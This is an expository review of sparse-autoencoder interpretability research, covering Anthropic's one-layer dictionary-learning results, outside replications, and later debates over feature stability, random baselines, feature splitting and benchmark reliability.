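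Working out how active 4,096 features are from only 512 numbers has no unique answer unless most of the features are inactive, and even then the exact answer is extremely hard to compute. Classic dictionary learning methods approximate it by repeated refinement. Bricken and colleagues tried several methods stronger than an autoencoder, but chose the autoencoder partly because it can learn from billions of examples. They also worried that a stronger method might recover information from the activations that the model itself can't use. An autoencoder's encoder is a single layer of weighted sums and ReLUs, much like the model's own MLP layer, so the model should also be able to pick out whatever the encoder can.

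Many hidden units stopped firing during training and so stopped learning. Four times in the first 100,000 of a million training steps, the researchers looked for units that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps and gave each one a new direction. They copied each direction from a randomly chosen activation vector, favoring vectors that the autoencoder was reconstructing badly. They set the unit's encoder weights to a fifth of the usual size so that it would fire weakly at first and not disturb the rest.

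The team trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 features and concentrated on one with 4,096. In that dictionary, 168 features never fired in a sample of 100 million tokens, and another 292 fired less than once per million tokens and looked abnormal in other ways. The researchers excluded both groups from their evaluation, leaving 3,636 features.

### One feature in detail

An autoencoder produces directions whether or not they mean anything, so Bricken and colleagues tested a few features closely, starting with one that seemed to respond to Arabic script. They built a detector that estimates how much more likely a piece of text is to occur in Arabic script than in the training data as a whole. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation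 is above 5. The weak activations could therefore be partly polysemantic, although they have less effect on the output.

The feature doesn't fire on all Arabic text. In a random sample it missed five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic word for "the", but another Arabic feature fired on each of them. The model also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the feature usually fires only on the second. Even so, the feature's activity correlated with the detector at 0.74 over 40 million tokens.

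To find out whether the model uses the feature, the researchers examined its effect on the output. The autoencoder had learned only from the MLP activations, so its training would not have made these effects match the feature's apparent meaning. The researchers multiplied the feature's direction through the model's remaining weights to calculate how much it raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. Most scores hardly changed, but the scores of a separate group of tokens used for writing Arabic script rose clearly. Removing the feature from the activations during Arabic passages made the model worse at predicting Arabic tokens and slightly better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue, but when they held the feature at its highest observed value, the model produced Arabic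 script instead.

No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic script. The researchers checked the 20 texts that activate each neuron most strongly and found Arabic in only one neuron's set, which contained one Arabic text, 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The feature's direction includes 27 neurons with weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron whose activity correlates best with the feature responds to a mixture of languages other than English, and Arabic accounts for only a small part of its activity. Someone who examined the model one neuron at a time would therefore have missed the feature.

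The paper gives similar evidence for features that respond to DNA sequences, Hebrew and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. Their correlations with detectors were 0.8, 0.55 and 0.38. The base64 figure is low at least partly because the detector also responds to hexadecimal numbers, for which the model has a separate feature. For DNA, nearly all the disagreements the researchers examined were sequences the detector had missed, for example because they contained a space. But the team had chosen these features because they are easy to test. Most features needed another kind of evaluation, because no simple rule can identify, for instance, text about fantasy games.

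### How interpretable the rest are

Adam Jermyn, one of the paper's authors, scored a random sample of features and neurons without knowing which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activation, divided into equal intervals, because a polysemantic neuron can look monosemantic when judged only by the texts that activate it most, as researchers had often done. He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons, giving points for how confident he was in his explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the text and the tokens whose scores the feature or neuron raised. The maximum was 14, and the team regarded anything above 8 as quite interpretable. The median was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he usually couldn't guess what a neuron represented.

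This is a very large difference, but it depends on the judgement of one person, who had helped develop the method and could probably often guess whether he was looking at a feature. The team used human scores because it had no metric it trusted more.

To test more features, the researchers asked Claude to write an explanation of each one from examples. In a separate conversation, Claude used only the explanation to predict how active the feature would be on other text. Its predictions were considerably better for features than for neurons. Claude was also given a list of tokens, half of them random, and judged which ones a feature should make more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

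The activation test deliberately included many examples in which the feature was active. When the researchers reweighted the results to match how rarely features fire in ordinary text, many features' scores fell close to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. They argued that this weighting is too harsh because almost all the weight goes to text where the feature is inactive, so even a few false positives sharply lower the score. Still, the drop suggests that many of Claude's explanations were too broad to predict exactly when a feature fires.

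*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a 2026 conference paper, also complicates the comparison with neurons. It reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computations as sparsely as autoencoder features do. On a standard test of subject-verb agreement, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Neurons may therefore be useful for tracing a particular behaviour even if most of them are hard to describe on their own.

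Interpretable features would be of limited use if they accounted for only a small part of what the layer does. To test this, Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much the model's loss increased. With 4,096 features, the increase was 21% of the increase from setting the activations to zero, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution. The dictionary with 131,072 features recovered 94.5%.

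The team acknowledged that these percentages are probably too flattering. A model performs very badly when a layer is suddenly removed, so almost any replacement looks good by comparison. In informal experiments, the researchers reached similarly high percentages by training a new transformer with a small MLP layer. The measure also counts features equally whether or not anyone can explain them. A stricter test would replace the activations with an AI's predictions from the written explanations, but the team estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single text of 4,096 tokens.

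### Confirmation from outside Anthropic

Other researchers had come to the same method first. In December 2022, Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published Conjecture's interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated artificial activations from twice as many known features as there were dimensions, and found to their surprise that a simple autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the features. The method still worked when the dictionary was several times larger than necessary. On a real six-layer language model, however, dictionaries of different sizes contained rather different features, and they couldn't tell whether any of them were right. They tentatively estimated that the model had more than 100,000 features. Sharkey later regretted giving a number, because people took it too seriously. He also suspected that the team had not trained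 the language-model autoencoders for long enough.

Sharkey then supervised a project parallel to Anthropic's. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) studied models with several layers, mostly looking at the residual stream rather than the MLP neurons. The number of layers matters because Bricken and colleagues had warned that their results might not carry over from a one-layer model, where a feature's effect on the output is almost linear. A member of Cunningham and Ewart's team wrote in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both groups were probably pleased to discover the other's similar work.

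Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 explain each feature and GPT-3.5 predict its activity from the explanation. In the early layers, their features scored far better than individual coordinates, random directions and the results of two standard statistical methods, principal and independent component analysis. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished by the last. The researchers also edited features to make the model name a different person when completing sentences such as "Alice gave a snack to". This took fewer edits than doing the same with principal components, which is evidence that the features affect what the model does.

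Their reconstructions still lost a lot of information. When they replaced the activations in one layer of a 70-million-parameter model with them, its perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens that a model is choosing between. Results on MLP layers, the part that Anthropic studied, were mixed. The features were often more interpretable than neurons, but so many never fired that there were sometimes fewer active features than neurons.

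The closest replication came from Neel Nanda, a researcher outside Anthropic who had seen the paper before publication. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) describes an autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on a different one-layer model that had 2,048 neurons and a smoother activation function than a ReLU. The autoencoder recovered 92% of the layer's contribution to the loss. Fixing every neuron at its average value recovered 25%, and measured from that baseline, the autoencoder's figure would be about 89%. Nanda looked at eight features, excluding those that fired very rarely, and could make sense of six. One responds to phrases such as "and I" and makes "'ll" more likely. About 92% of the features were spread over many neurons, which supports the claim that dictionary learning finds more than a few neurons that were already easy to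 interpret.

About 60% of Nanda's features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000 and didn't seem to mean anything. For reasons he couldn't explain, their encoder weights nearly all pointed in the same direction, and on one input 95% of them fired together, yet their decoder directions had little in common. A second autoencoder with a different random seed had the same shared direction, which suggested that the direction reflected something real in the model. When Nanda prevented the autoencoder from using it, a new cluster formed around another direction.

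Anthropic's researchers proposed an explanation in February 2024. These features had never found a useful direction, so whenever one fired, training reduced its weights, except those on a few neurons that are weakly active on almost all text. Because the autoencoder subtracts a baseline from its input, these neurons provide a nearly constant signal, and weight on them acts like a more negative bias that keeps the feature silent. All the failing features would end up with weight on the same neurons, which would explain why they share a direction and why that direction returns with a new random seed. In the team's own very wide dictionaries, most features had ended up in such a cluster, so the number of useful features was far smaller than the size of the dictionary.

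## Whether the features are the model's own units: the dispute since 2023

Readers on AI safety forums mostly welcomed the October paper, and they raised many of the points that were later disputed. One reader pointed out that in a one-layer model, a feature is roughly a direction in which the MLP layer can push the model's predictions. On this view, a feature for "the" in materials science is less strange, because it is active when the layer raises the scores of words such as "magnetic" and "coupling", which often follow "the" in the materials science papers in the training text. Another reader asked how the model could use more features than neurons with no ReLU afterwards to filter out the interference, and suggested that the softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, might do the filtering. Others doubted that the result would help with much more capable systems, because success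 on one model gives little assurance about a model built differently.

The blogger Scott Alexander explained the paper to general readers in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*. He described the 512-neuron model as simulating a larger AI whose neurons are the features. His main example was a feature for "God", which makes "bless", "forbid", "damn" and "-zilla" more likely to come next. The neuron that contributes most to this feature fires mainly on non-English text. Alexander expected an AI with more simulated neurons to separate God from Godzilla. But Anthropic enlarged only the dictionary in its experiments, and researchers still disagree about whether the extra features belong to the model or to the dictionary. In a later post there, *The Story So Far*, Alexander called the 2023 result the first big breakthrough in this line of research.

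Other groups soon took up the method. Nanda released his training code and two trained autoencoders with *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*. Google DeepMind's *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team* used an autoencoder to examine a steering vector, a direction added to a model's activations to make its writing angrier. The most active feature at the end of the word "Anger" responded to anger, but it made up only 16% of the total feature activity on that token.

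### The model, the data or the method

A model's activations depend on the text it reads as well as on what it has learned, and an autoencoder adds biases of its own. To test how much the features reflected the model itself, Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer on the same text with a different random seed, then trained an autoencoder on its activations. For each feature of the first model, they found the feature of the second whose activity correlated best with it. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. The Arabic, DNA and Hebrew features had counterparts with correlations above 0.9.

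Features with similar activity generally had similar effects when the researchers counted only the effect on the token that actually came next. Their effects could differ when measured across all possible next tokens. For example, the activity of two features that fire on "pone", an abbreviation for the journal PLOS One, has a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on the scores of all tokens correlate negatively. Both strongly raise the score of the full stop that follows the abbreviation, and their other effects are interference on tokens that were already unlikely.

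Bricken and colleagues called this "the most minimal version of universality one could hope for", since the two transformers had the same design and the same training text. They gave more weight to resemblances with other models, such as the base64 neuron they had found in earlier work, though they saw no clear counterpart to the emotion neurons that other researchers had found in a model trained on images and text. A match between two models trained on the same text also can't show whether a feature comes from learning or from the text.

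To get a comparison model that had learned nothing, the researchers shuffled the entries within each of the trained transformer's weight matrices. They then trained an autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "nature". Others, which the researchers could not interpret, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or computer code. The researchers concluded that training gives the activations a richer structure than the text alone would.

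Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar test on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the trained weights with random numbers with the same mean and variance, trained autoencoders on the residual stream, and asked a language model to explain 100 features from each autoencoder. The language model then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage had activated the feature. For the largest Pythia model, the scores with trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell to about chance only when the researchers replaced every token with fresh random numbers, so that the same word had different numbers each time it appeared.

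But the features differed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they were more abstract, while features in random models responded to only one or a few tokens in every layer, much like those Bricken and colleagues had seen after shuffling. A feature that fires only on "nature" is easy to explain, so a network can score well without having learned anything. The result therefore casts more doubt on the scores than on the features. It also applies less to the 2023 paper than to later work, because the scores did distinguish trained from random networks when the models were small.

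Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed. They paired the features of two autoencoders one to one and counted a pair as shared if the two features' encoder directions and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones 0). Two autoencoders with 131,000 features each, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. Two with about 33,000 features each, trained on a much smaller Pythia model, shared 42%. Across nine runs on the Pythia model, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

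These figures can't be compared directly with the median correlation of 0.72, though they look far worse. Bricken and colleagues compared when features fire, because directions in two separately trained models have no common axes. Paulo and Belrose compared directions within one model and applied a cut-off. Their autoencoders were also much larger than the one with 4,096 features, and most used a newer design called TopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the most active features. The overlap shrank as dictionaries grew, and it was larger for autoencoders with the L1 penalty used in 2023. Earlier studies of small L1 autoencoders on GPT-2 had found more than 90% of features in common. The 2023 experiment, with its smaller dictionary and L1 penalty, was therefore a favourable case for finding overlap.

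In February 2026, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues also kept the model and text fixed in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but limited what the autoencoder could learn. They froze the decoder at its random starting values in one version and the encoder in another. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to where they started. On Gemma 2 2B, this version nearly matched fully trained autoencoders, scoring 0.87 against their 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying concepts from single features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact about a thing without disturbing others.

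"Random" is not quite accurate for the soft-frozen version, though. A direction of length 1 can have a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so this leaves a lot of room for learning. The fully frozen versions did worse, explaining 58% and 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a trained autoencoder. They were also less good at editing facts.

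But at one setting, the version with a fully frozen decoder matched the trained one at identifying concepts, with an accuracy of 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of features, some will fit a concept by chance. They criticize how researchers evaluate autoencoders but do not reject the method itself.

The 2023 claim that features belong to the model depends mainly on their effects on the output, which neither the shuffled model nor the interpretability scores test. This evidence is less independent than it looks if the forum reader was right that activations in a final layer are nearly the same thing as changes to the model's predictions. A more convincing test would use a deep model and a measure on which features from trained networks score clearly higher than all the random baselines. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are, and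 Korznikov and colleagues recommend running the frozen versions alongside every new design.

### Whether there is one right set of features

Features could reflect the model accurately and still be only one of many ways to divide it up. Bricken and colleagues encountered this problem when they varied the dictionary's size. With 512 features, one responded to base64. With 4,096, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. The researchers called this feature splitting.

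One of the three features responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The digit feature made another digit less likely to come next, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. The third feature responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. It had puzzled the researchers until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces.

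"Towards Monosemanticity" conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would find an ideal set of features, and that smaller dictionaries merge similar features into broader ones. If so, choosing the wrong size does little harm, because a smaller dictionary describes the same features in less detail. When the dictionary grew, however, features could merge as well as split, so they did not form a neat tree.

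Splitting also produced unexpected features. One large dictionary had more than a hundred for the word "the", each for a different context, such as physics or mathematics. Olah calls this a local code, as opposed to a compositional code, which would have one feature for "the" and another for physics. Bricken and colleagues thought the model might use the local code to some extent. With separate features, the model can only add the next-word scores that suit "the" to those that suit physics, whereas a single feature for "the" in physics allows a sharper prediction.

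They also considered that their L1 penalty might be responsible. For example, suppose "the" and physics have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are fully active. Representing them with two separate features takes a total activity of 2, but a single feature pointing halfway between them produces the same vector with an activity of only √2 ≈ 1.41. If the dictionary has room for the combined feature, the penalty favours it, even when the model represents the two properties separately.

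A similar preference can damage general features. Paulo and Belrose describe an example from work by David Chanin and colleagues, in which an autoencoder has one feature for words that start with L and another for the token "lion". The "lion" feature can also encode the fact that the word starts with L, and the general feature then does not activate on it. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. It is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use a feature as an alarm, because a feature can seem to have a clear meaning and still miss particular cases.

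Patrick Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that autoencoder features are not "canonical" units, meaning a single basic set that every good analysis would find. They found that features varied with dictionary size, and that a second autoencoder could split the first one's features into more specific ones. A feature that looks basic may therefore be a mixture, which casts doubt on the idea that larger dictionaries gradually approach an ideal set.

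Bricken and colleagues had already suggested that splitting might never end if some features are manifolds, continuous ranges that take up several dimensions. For example, if a model represented the angle of a curve as a position on a circle, an autoencoder that can use only a few features at a time would approximate the circle with separate points. A larger dictionary would use more points, and no number would be correct. In that case, they wrote, the question of how many features there are may not be well posed.

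Another problem is that one direction can represent two unrelated things. Anthropic's January 2024 update described an artificially restricted model in which one neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" in "diplomacy". The model made sensible predictions in both cases, so it was using the strength of the signal to distinguish them.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, partly defend the view that the features are the model's own units. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 with different random seeds. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs, and most features appeared in either nearly all runs (stable) or almost none (unstable). Removing stable features made the reconstruction and the model's predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable ones did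 little harm. The unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as fragments of words.

The unstable features did not recur individually, but together they covered the same region of activation space across runs. Different runs seem to divide this region along different axes, as one would expect if some concepts take up several dimensions. Gerasimov and colleagues also collected features from several runs and started a new autoencoder from those most likely to recur. It had far fewer unstable features and reconstructed the activations about as well as an ordinary one, so instability seems partly fixable, at least in a small model.

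Instability also does not prove that no true set of features exists. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Three of the four autoencoder designs they tried explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. When they made some features much more common than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other designs only 7–9%. Almost all the recovered features were common ones. An autoencoder can therefore miss a true set of features even when it reconstructs the activations well.

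If a model had a true set of features, reconstruction error should fall as the dictionary grew to the size of that set, then level off. Anthropic's team looked for this levelling off in small networks that recognise handwritten digits, and reported in January 2024 that they had not found it. The features made sense, since many matched a particular way of writing a digit, but the researchers could not tell whether they were more than clusters of similar images. They left open whether features are "just a pragmatically useful abstraction". A year later, Paulo and Belrose favoured the view that they are.

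### Whether the method scales and is useful

Bricken and colleagues expected the next obstacle to be mostly engineering. An autoencoder with 100 features per neuron, applied to a single layer of 10,000 neurons, would have about 20 billion parameters and might cost more to train than the model. By January 2024 the team had found features in an eight-layer model. Features in the last layer resembled those in the one-layer model, while features in the middle layers were more abstract and included one for strong negative emotions.

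In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (May 2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. They found features related to deception and sycophancy, two of the team's concerns from the previous July. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The engineering had gone well, but the researchers acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model computes.

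Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models, which let researchers test the method without training their own. The autoencoders did poorly in several of these tests. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared classifiers built on autoencoder features with simple probes trained directly on activations, and found no consistent advantage for the autoencoders. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that prompting steered a model's behaviour better than autoencoder features did. In 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind also reported negative results on practical tasks.

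A probe has an advantage in such comparisons because researchers train it on labelled examples of the concept they care about, and it can use everything in the activations. An autoencoder learns without labels and loses any information it fails to reconstruct.

Some of the benchmarks are at fault, which could help defenders of sparse autoencoders. In May 2026, Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* audited six metrics in SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. Chanin scored the same autoencoder repeatedly, followed scores during training, and, where possible, checked them against artificial data with known features. Two metrics failed. Both measure how a classifier changes when researchers switch off the features linked to a particular concept. When 500 features were switched off, scores on both metrics fell as training went on, as if training made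 the autoencoder worse.

The other four metrics were sounder but noisier than researchers had assumed, and most could not reliably distinguish similar autoencoders. Chanin estimates that scores from two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 to show a meaningful difference on the standard test of identifying a concept from one feature. The gap between trained and soft-frozen autoencoders on that kind of test was 0.03. Averaging over several runs would lower the threshold, but the test's imprecision may explain part of the near-tie that Korznikov and colleagues found.

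The audit does not overturn the unfavorable comparison of autoencoders with probes, however. The most reliable metric Chanin tested was an expanded probing metric, based on work by Kantamneni and colleagues, that uses 113 datasets instead of the usual five. A simple probe is probably the better choice for detecting something that researchers can already describe and collect examples of.

Defenders reply that the main purpose of autoencoders is to discover concepts that nobody thought to look for. The 2023 feature for base64-encoded text is a good example, since no one would have trained a probe to find it. This defence is reasonable, but the results on random seeds limit it. If two runs on the same model share only 30% of their features, the absence of a concept from one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Running several autoencoders would help but would take more compute.

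Probing benchmarks cannot test this defence, because they start from a list of known concepts. In a fairer test, researchers would hide an unusual behaviour in a model and give two other groups the same amount of time to find it, one with an autoencoder and the other with every other tool available. To support the defence, the first group would need to find the behaviour more often, across many models and kinds of behaviour.
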